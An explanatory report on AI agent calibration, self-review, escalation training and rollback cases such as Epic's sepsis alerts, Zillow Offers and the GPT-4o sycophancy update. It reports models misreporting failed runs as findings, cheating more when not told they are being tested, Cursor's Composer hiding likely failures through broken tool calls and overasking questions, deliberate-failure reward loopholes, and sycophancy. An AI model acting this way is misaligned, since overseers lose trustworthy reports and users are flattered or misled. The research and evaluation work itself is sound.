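Many tasks have no automatic test, so an operator may ask the agent whether its work is good enough. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference would approve its own work even when it wasn't good enough.

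*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of the tests that self-review could miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Using a different model as the reviewer may remove some favouritism, but not necessarily overconfidence. In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those from another company's model, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Forecasts were too high in every combination of models. Using a more capable reviewer may not help either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less biased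 towards their own work, and were sometimes more so.

### What is known about the strongest models

Most of the numerical evidence on overconfidence comes from older or smaller models. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the three in the SWE-bench Pro study are also several generations old. Two of the three models in *Blind Spots* have only about 9 billion parameters. There are fewer tests of stronger models, and not all of them show overconfidence.

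Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were flawed. For the other 87, the model forecast an average 62% chance of success, and it resolved nine (10%).

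The AUROC was 0.71, so this model resembles a weaker version of agent A. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success. With only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model also chose its own problems, which probably increased the overconfidence, because a model choosing promising problems tends to include those whose chances it has overestimated.

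Other tests found underconfidence. In quick experiments reported in *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 5 December 2026), recent models underestimated their general capabilities. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, gave itself about the same capability score as the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave itself. Models barely changed their estimates after getting web access and tools to test themselves. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered all the scored questions correctly with an average confidence of 79%. Its AUROC couldn't be calculated because there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

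One possible explanation for these results is that strong models give middling forecasts too often, which would make them overconfident on very hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. The tests are too different to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason not to use results on easy tasks to correct forecasts for hard ones.

An agent may recognise a limit but not act on it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that it should have abandoned, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of them (84%), but it also abandoned the task for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26 (41%).

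### A test an operator can run

For an agent that settles home insurance claims from start to finish, a test could go as follows:

1. Collect in-scope, borderline and out-of-scope tasks. These could be ordinary burst pipes, burst pipes in a house that is partly let to tenants, and battery fires. Include pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether the policy document is available, so that the agent should finish one task and escalate the other.
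2. Run each task twice in a copy of the system that can't send payments. The first time, require an attempt, because an escalated task has no result against which to score the forecast. The second time, let the agent escalate.
3. Have a separate copy of the model forecast success before the required attempt, halfway through and at the end. At the end, ask for a list of faults first.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen the forecasts grade the results. On the second run, count both failures to escalate and needless escalations.
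5. For each type of task, compare the success rate with the average forecast and calculate AUROC at all three points. Check whether the forecasts do better than simply knowing the type of task or the number of steps so far.
6. Use half the results to correct the forecasts or choose a cutoff, and check it on the other half. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

Both kinds of escalation error matter because fixing one can worsen the other. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used only tasks that an agent should abandon to adjust the software around it. The agent's success rate on 32 new retail tasks that it could have completed fell from 59% to 28%, and its handling of new impossible tasks didn't improve.

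The split by type is equally important. Suppose that the insurer tests 100 tasks of each type and gets these results:

| Type of task | Success rate | Average forecast before |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | 90% | 92% |
| Borderline | 60% | 85% |
| Out of scope | 20% | 80% |
| All | 57% | 86% |

If every task of a given type gets the same forecast, AUROC is 0.5 within each type but 0.82 for all 300 tasks together. The overall figure looks good, but the insurer could do just as well by looking up the type of claim. If it wants the agent to handle only claims with at least a 75% chance of success, the raw forecasts would let all 300 through, while the measured success rates would admit only the in-scope ones. (The right minimum depends on the costs of errors and reviews.)

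One hundred tasks per type are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 10 points, but not to measure AUROC precisely. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75, and halving its width would take about 400 tasks. The borderline tasks also have to be hard enough that the agent fails some of them.

The tasks should look like ordinary work, because an agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in 7% when a line was added identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

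## Training an agent to escalate out-of-scope cases

If a test shows that an agent takes on battery claims it can't settle, the operator can block those claims with a fixed rule, or developers can train the agent to escalate them. Training has to teach the agent both to estimate its chance of success and to act on that estimate given the costs of an error and a review. For example, when an error costs as much as four reviews, the agent should escalate any case where its chance of being right is below 75%. An agent that puts its chance at 90% when the truth is 50% will take the case even if it applies this rule perfectly. Better forecasts won't help an agent that correctly puts its chance at 50% and takes the case anyway.

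### Acting on a known chance of success

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested the second skill on its own. They gave eight models from four families records of real human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate. To keep this choice separate from the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. For instance, they might tell it that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved.

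Each model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it would escalate half of the time. The estimates were 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the threshold was above 100%, which means that by the fitted line they would escalate most cases even when certain to be right. Neither size nor architecture predicted the threshold. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary escalation, and nobody had told the models that. An operator who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano would get a far more cautious agent without having asked for one.

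DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages hid some of the error. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low for one group of loans and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

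Next, they restored the accuracy figure and told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy figure and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy figure and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
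| Accuracy figure, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the costs made almost no difference unless the model was also allowed to reason about them. An operator can try combining the costs with reasoning right away, since this requires no training.

Training worked better still. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples in which the model reads the accuracy figure, converts it to an error rate, multiplies by the cost ratio and compares the result with 1. The examples covered three of the four types of decision and six cost ratios between 2 and 50. The model then chose correctly every time on the fourth type, film choices, which it had not been trained on. It had evidently learned a general procedure, although ordinary software can do the same multiplication without training. As DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out, every tool call an agent makes is also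 a decision not to ask for help. Training makes most sense when these decisions are too scattered for software to catch.

The procedure needs an accuracy figure, which real cases don't provide. When the researchers removed the figure, the trained model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Even that share overstates how well the model judges individual cases. A model that assumes 80% accuracy for every case will act when an error costs twice as much as a review and escalate when it costs ten times as much, and both choices will often be correct. At a cost ratio of 4, the 75% threshold is close to the models' typical accuracy, so the model has to tell easy cases from hard ones. At that ratio, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

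### A reward for stating the true probability

Developers can teach the missing estimate by *reinforcement learning*, in which they score each attempt with a number, the reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If c is the agent's stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier reward is

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the agent's true chance of success is p, it receives 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. The average works out as

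average reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when c = p, so the best forecast is the true probability. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average if it states 30%, 0.70 if it states 0%, and 0.43 if it states 90%.

Some sensible-looking rewards lack this property. If the developers used 1 − |c − Y|, the same agent would earn 0.58 on average by saying 30% and 0.70 by saying 0%, so training would push its forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

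The Brier reward also has a loophole. With a truthful forecast, the average is 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when success is either certain or impossible. An agent with a 60% chance earns 0.76 by trying its best, but it could earn 1 by failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by scoring correctness as well. Their reward is

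reward = Y − (c − Y)²

With a truthful forecast, the average reward is p², where p is the chance of success, so a higher p always raises the reward. The paper shows that a logarithmic score wouldn't work in place of the squared term. An attempt with a 50% chance of success and a truthful forecast would then average −0.19, while a deliberate failure would get 0.

Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is for single answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA in which some paragraphs needed for an answer were missing. They compared it with the same model trained only to be correct. The table gives the expected calibration error, in percentage points, on new HotpotQA questions and averaged over six unfamiliar question sets.

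| Model | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53 | 40 |
| Trained only to be correct | 37 | 46 |
| Trained with RLCR | 3 | 21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point. Telling the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty between answering and stating its confidence reduced the error on unfamiliar questions only from 46 to 39 points, much less than changing the reward did.

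The unfamiliar questions are the closest here to out-of-scope cases. Ordinary training made calibration on them worse, while RLCR cut the calibration error to roughly half its level before training. But an average error of 21 points can easily put a case on the wrong side of a threshold, and Damani and colleagues say that the remaining error is often high.

### Using the result of a whole task as the label

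When an agent takes 30 steps to settle a claim, several actions may be reasonable at each step, so there is no single correct answer to check each one against. Only the final result shows whether the task succeeded. Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore uses that result as the label for every step. At each step the agent states the chance that the whole task will succeed, and the Brier reward scores this forecast once the task ends.

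In the first experiments, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. The table shows how well the model's confidence at each step separated successful attempts from failed ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
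| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The last column shows that in two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output beats the trained agent. The step number helps because failed attempts last longer. When the agent worked live in ALFWorld, 20% of its attempts succeeded, but only about 6% of all steps belonged to a successful attempt, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long. An agent can therefore get a good AUROC just by becoming less confident as an attempt goes on.

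To check for this, Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that step number and length could explain. The trained agent's AUROC was then 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance, so training had added information beyond step number and length. The WebShop figure is based on only about 20 successful steps. On WebShop, the exact reward formula hardly mattered. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without any reward for confidence. One of the six was the 1 − |c − Y| formula, which can teach an agent to rank cases even though it makes the confidence percentages unreliable.

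#### What the live agent learned

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own attempts in ALFWorld, six per task. Four versions of the reward reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 48% to 8–16%, closer to the true success rate of about 6% of steps. A constant forecast of 6% would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.05, close to the trained agents' scores of 0.044 to 0.054.

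Better evidence comes from the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number hardly predicts the outcome. The AUROC for these steps rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. A control agent, which Hathidara rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format, didn't improve on either measure. The agents' forecasts improved without lowering their success rate, which stayed at about 20%.

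The improvement came from distinguishing between tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training produced no detectable gain in early AUROC, which was 0.61 before training and 0.59–0.66 after. Only 15 to 20 tasks had attempts of both kinds, so the comparison could have missed a modest gain. In TextWorld, same-task comparisons improved at the first step, but the gain disappeared by the end of the task. The agent may also have just learned to state its confidence in the required format more often. In live WebShop, success rates were below 2%, which left too few successes to judge.

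Telling tasks apart is the more useful ability for out-of-scope cases, because the best time to escalate a battery claim is before the agent starts work on it. Training raised the AUROC of the agent's first-step confidence from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70. This improvement wouldn't help much with an ordinary burst-pipe claim that starts to go wrong at step 20. Training also didn't improve the overall choice of which tasks to attempt. If the agent attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35–36% afterwards. The untrained agent could already rank whole tasks well after seeing the results of one or two actions, so training mainly let it rank them earlier.

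### When the stronger helper fails too

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can stop partway through a task and hand it to a larger one. The rule is to escalate when the small model's chance of success is below

helper's chance of success − (cost of escalating / cost of an error) + (cost of the remaining steps / cost of an error)

The first two terms are the threshold for learning to defer. The third accounts for the work saved by giving up early. For example, if the penalty for an error is 20 and finishing the task would add a penalty of 0.4, the third term raises the threshold by two percentage points.

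This rule assumes the agent must escalate now or not at all. An agent that can also escalate later should often wait for more evidence. In a simulation, the simple rule escalated 68% of tasks and achieved 93.4% accuracy, while a rule that accounted for the value of waiting escalated 40% and achieved 96.0%, at lower cost.

Shaikh also proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, bad forecasts add at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the forecast and the best available estimate. If an error costs 20 and the average gap is 5 percentage points, the extra cost could be as high as 1 per case, the same as the cost of sending every case to review. The most damaging forecasts are confident and wrong. When 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation had the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%.

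A small real test used 257 short programming tasks and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Shaikh used a simple statistical model to estimate the small model's chance of success, without retraining it, from the probabilities it assigned to each piece of code as it wrote. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved 54 of the 97 tasks the small one failed, so even escalating exactly the right tasks would have raised accuracy only to 83.3%.

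With a threshold of 50%, the small model escalated 37% of the tasks, on average after writing 29% of its answer, and accuracy was 74.7%. Escalating the same share at random would have given about 69%, so the forecasts added between five and six percentage points. The two models together generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model would have by finishing everything itself, but each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation.

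The shared failures also affect the threshold. The large model's chance of success was 81% over all the tasks but 56% on those the small model had failed. If the penalty is 20 for an error and 1 for escalating, and the operator ignores the remaining steps, the threshold falls from 76% to 51% when the helper's chance of success is taken as 56% instead of 81%. An operator should therefore measure how well the helper does on the cases it will actually receive. Some cases will be too hard for both the agent and the helper, and those need to go elsewhere, such as to a specialist.

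Shaikh recommends keeping the forecast separate from the rule that uses it. If prices change or a better helper becomes available, the operator can recalculate the threshold in minutes without retraining anything.

### Turning late outcomes into training labels

In all of these experiments, the label was available as soon as the attempt ended, whereas the home insurer may wait four months for one. Developers have trained models on real-world outcomes, but with much shorter delays.

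Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has used programmers' reactions to train a model to hold back suggestions they are unlikely to accept. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the reduction was almost entirely in unwanted ones. Users' reactions reached the next round of training in under two hours.

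*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on outcomes that became known a day after the forecast. Every evening, three small open models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether Dallas would reach a certain temperature. The system stored each forecast with its searches. The following evening, it looked up the outcomes, calculated the Brier reward and trained the models. Over eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports better calibration from training on events that resolve after the forecast.

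Han and colleagues' models forecast events they had no part in, whereas a claims agent has to forecast the result of its own work. No experiment described here trained an agent on outcomes of its own work that took months to arrive. A procedure for doing so could combine parts that researchers have tried with others that are still only proposals:

1. **Save the forecast.** Before anything happens to a claim, store the inputs, the agent's intended decision and its stated chance of being right. Han and colleagues stored forecasts in this way. Saving an intended decision even for claims that the agent escalates is a proposal, and it would show whether the escalation was necessary.
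2. **Attach the outcome when it arrives.** Cursor has done this within hours and Han and colleagues after a day. They leave longer delays to future work.
3. **Correct for missing outcomes.** Give each labelled case a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of getting a label. This is standard in statistics but untried in the training experiments above.
4. **Train the forecast with the Brier reward.** Researchers have done this for world events and for simulated tasks, but not for months-old office work.
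5. **Test on later cases.** Han and colleagues compared all their daily versions on questions from a single day after training. The insurer should also test on a type of claim that it left out of training, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did with the film choices.
6. **Let software apply the threshold.** Shaikh tried a fixed threshold on the programming tasks. Adjusting it as costs change is straightforward in principle, but that test didn't include it.

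Long delays also mean that by the time a label arrives, the insurer may be using a newer version of the agent, and the old version's mistakes are a poor guide to how well the new one will do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours, partly so that each version learns from its own behaviour.

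An insurer can't do that, but it may not have to. If the late outcome reveals the correct answer, such as whether a battery claim was valid, that answer can be used to test any version of the agent. The current agent could attempt the stored claim several times in a copy of the system that can't send payments, and the insurer could score each forecast against the known answer. This would also supply the repeated attempts that Hathidara's method uses. The approach wouldn't work if the old version's actions affected the outcome, for example if a claim went wrong because the agent sent a contractor a confusing email.

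Late labels are also scarce, which tempts developers to train on the same few cases many times. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), enough repetition can drive forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Stopping training early is one remedy.

### Labels from the wrong cases

Outcomes that arrive late are rarely a representative sample. Suppose that 5% of the insurer's refusals are wrong, but adjusters reverse 60% of those that customers appeal. An agent trained only on appealed refusals would learn that its refusals have a 40% chance of being right, when the true figure is 95%, and would escalate far too many cases. The Brier reward can't correct this, because it trains the agent to estimate the probability for whatever cases the developers use. Training on labels from a random audit of refusals would correct it.

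Discarding cases without labels is risky for the same reason. Han and colleagues discarded an average of 36% of their questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time. This may do little harm for questions about daily weather and prices. But the claims still in dispute after six months are probably the hardest, and an agent trained without them would be overconfident on the cases it should escalate.

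An agent can even learn to exploit failures that go unpenalised. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call (a badly formed request to read a file or run a command). Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them. This suggests that the model could already recognise some of the tasks beyond its ability, and that training had rewarded it for hiding them. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) similarly gives a missing forecast the worst possible score in one version of its reward.

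### Escalating everything

If training penalizes errors but not escalation, the safest behaviour for an agent is never to act. Something close to this happened with Composer. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often welcome, but the reward never discouraged Composer from asking more of them, and its rate of edits would have fallen steeply if the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

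The obvious remedy is for the reward to charge for each escalation, in proportion to what a review costs.

Training only the agent's forecast and letting software decide whether to escalate also works, since the agent then gains nothing by escalating. Developers still have to reward success, or the agent could learn to fail on purpose and forecast the failure. The operator should check a sample of escalated cases to see how often the agent's intended decision was right. If it was right 99% of the time and the threshold is 95%, the agent is escalating cases it should have kept.

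### Slow reviewers

Training can also make an agent escalate too rarely. If the reward includes customer satisfaction and reviewers take a week, customers will be unhappy with almost every escalated claim. The agent may then learn to settle claims it should have handed over, because a quick wrong answer often gets better ratings than a slow right one. This is a prediction from how rewards work, and the experiments above don't test it.

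Some reluctance to escalate is reasonable when reviewers are overloaded. Suppose an agent escalates 30 claims a day and adjusters can review 25. After 20 working days, 100 claims are waiting, and each new one waits four days. Adding a claim to that queue takes up an adjuster's time and delays every claim behind it.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this situation with a small language model that answers medical questions and experts who are always right. When the experts could review questions as fast as they arrived, a rule that accounted for the queue did no better than one that ignored it. When they were slower, accounting for the queue was essential to keeping costs low. The model also learns its accuracy from completed reviews, so a backlog delays the labels it learns from as well as the answers.

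The queue can change in a day, but retraining on outcomes that arrive late takes months. An agent trained during a staff shortage to escalate less would keep doing so after the insurer hired more adjusters. It makes more sense for the agent to report its chance of success and for software to set the escalation threshold from the current queue length. The insurer may still want a fixed list of claims that always go to a person, however long the wait.

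### Cases unlike anything in training

The hardest objection is that training on past outcomes only teaches an agent where it has failed before. There are no past outcomes for new kinds of case, such as the insurer's first battery claims. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested this problem on simple agents in games and simulated robot tasks. Each agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones, where it could hand control to an expert it had never worked with. Handing over control carried a penalty.

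The researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random moments, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several. A rule based on the agent's confidence did better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19. The researchers also trained a rule directly on the unfamiliar tasks with the expert present, which a real operator couldn't do in advance. This rule did substantially better in 10 environments, so good rules exist, but training on familiar tasks alone didn't produce them.

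One of their techniques may be worth borrowing. To choose a rule without seeing the new tasks, they trained a weak agent on only a few of the familiar tasks and used the normal agent as its expert. The rule that worked best for this pair was often a good choice for the normal agent and the real expert. An insurer could similarly train a version of its forecast without any theft claims and see whether it escalates them. But a language model's earlier training will have included text about theft, so passing this test would be weaker evidence than it looks.

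Even a method that learned perfectly from outcomes would learn too late to help the first customers. If the agent decides 300 battery claims a month, gets half of them wrong, and labels take four months to arrive, it will make about 600 wrong decisions before the first label. Collecting enough labels and retraining takes longer still. So from the first day, the insurer still needs the fixed rule that sends every battery claim to an adjuster. The adjusters' decisions are also labels, and they arrive within days, so the insurer can use them to train the agent and to decide when the agent is ready to take over.

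## Deciding on a rollback: what documented cases show

Keeping battery claims away from an agent from the first day is easy to plan because nobody depends on the agent yet, but withdrawing a system that people already use is harder. The operator usually has to decide before the late outcomes arrive, and often before anyone knows the cause. Because the right remedy depends on the cause, a fast decision can be the wrong one. Five documented cases show what the operators knew and how long they took to find out.

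### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83, which means a patient with sepsis should score higher than one without it about four times in five.

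In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt untenable, according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed that the rise was real and widespread. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and the third week after, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

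Two papers explain the rise in alerts differently. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and attribute them to a distribution shift, because the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the alerts off. The study of 24 hospitals, which he also co-wrote, is more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and would have set off more alerts even if the model was as accurate as before. But cancellations can't fully explain the rise, because sending healthy patients home doesn't add alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were newly admitted or getting worse, and the study didn't test how many of those alerts were false.

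The pause was defensible even if the alerts were correct. Nurses who are short of time may be unable to act on them, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

There is better evidence that the model was weak before the pandemic. Wong, Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the patients with an alert, 12% developed sepsis, compared with about 7% of all patients.

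Epic's own figure was higher partly because of its labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition. But hospitals buy such a model for early warning, which Epic's headline metric measured poorly.

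The nurses' complaints were a much faster indicator than the validation, which appeared more than a year after the pause. But the complaints could reveal only that there were too many alerts. Finding the missed cases required a comparison with patients' outcomes, because nurses couldn't complain about alerts they never received.

Michigan later resumed using the model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four health systems, including Michigan, that had all used the original version for alerts before switching to a second one. Epic released the second version in 2022, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Over 227,091 visits, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the original. But at thresholds that caught 60%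 of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's could have missed many more cases or raised many more false alerts.

In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original Epic sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports an average AUROC of 0.65 for it. The model may work better in some hospitals than others, since the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. At Michigan the model was probably never good enough, and the pandemic made its weakness harder to tolerate.

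### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It used an algorithm to help set prices, then renovated the homes and resold them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). Each purchase could be judged against the home's eventual sale price, which came months after the decision to buy.

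Zillow (2021) reported on 2 November that revenue from Zillow Offers had reached $1.17 billion in the third quarter of 2021, up 531% from a year earlier. In the same announcement, the company wrote down its unsold homes by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It also said it would close Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of the company's staff.

Zillow's managers had a more relevant measure than revenue, the average return per home after costs. But a company filing defined it to cover only homes sold during the period (Zillow, 2021). Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so most of its recent purchases had no effect on the figure. The value of its unsold homes had grown from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months. A good return in one quarter therefore mostly reflected purchases from earlier quarters,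 when Zillow paid different prices. Zillow could have had an earlier warning if it had grouped homes by month of purchase and compared what it paid for each group with what those homes would currently sell for.

Barton blamed the forecasts, saying that their error rate had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible", as The Real Deal (2021) reported. There are at least three other explanations:

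- Managers may have pushed too hard for volume. A shareholders' complaint from the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check (2026) alleges that they thought the pricing model was valuing homes too low and causing the company to miss its targets. If they raised offers in response, part of the overpayment was their decision and not the model's error.
- The business needed a lot of money. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* gives this as a second reason for closing it, and more accurate forecasts would only partly have helped.
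- Renovations were slow. When Zillow paused the business two weeks before closing it, it blamed a labour shortage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). The November results also mention limited capacity for renovation and resale. Delays would have made forecasting harder, because the company had to predict prices further ahead.

The write-down was based on a forecast, and Zillow's next forecast proved too pessimistic. The company expected to lose a further $240–265 million on the value of its homes in the fourth quarter, but it lost $93 million because resale prices were higher than expected, as Zillow (2022) told shareholders. It still lost an average of $24,738 before interest on each home sold that quarter, so it doesn't appear to have closed the business over a false alarm.

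Zillow's algorithm was probably never good enough for a business that had to hold homes for months, unless the shareholders are right that managers caused most of the overpayment. Zillow had no better version to restore. It also could not undo its purchases, and it kept acquiring homes after the announcement because it had already committed to buy them.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

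OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model on stored questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. However, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and released the update.

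The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and one change in the update was an extra training reward based on the same ratings. A model that has learned to win users' approval will tend to do well on such tests.

OpenAI acted quickly, and the whole episode lasted about five days. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

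The GPT‑4o update was faulty, but the exact cause is less certain. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's later account suggests that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The model's memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI could roll back the update without settling the cause, because the previous version contained none of the new changes.

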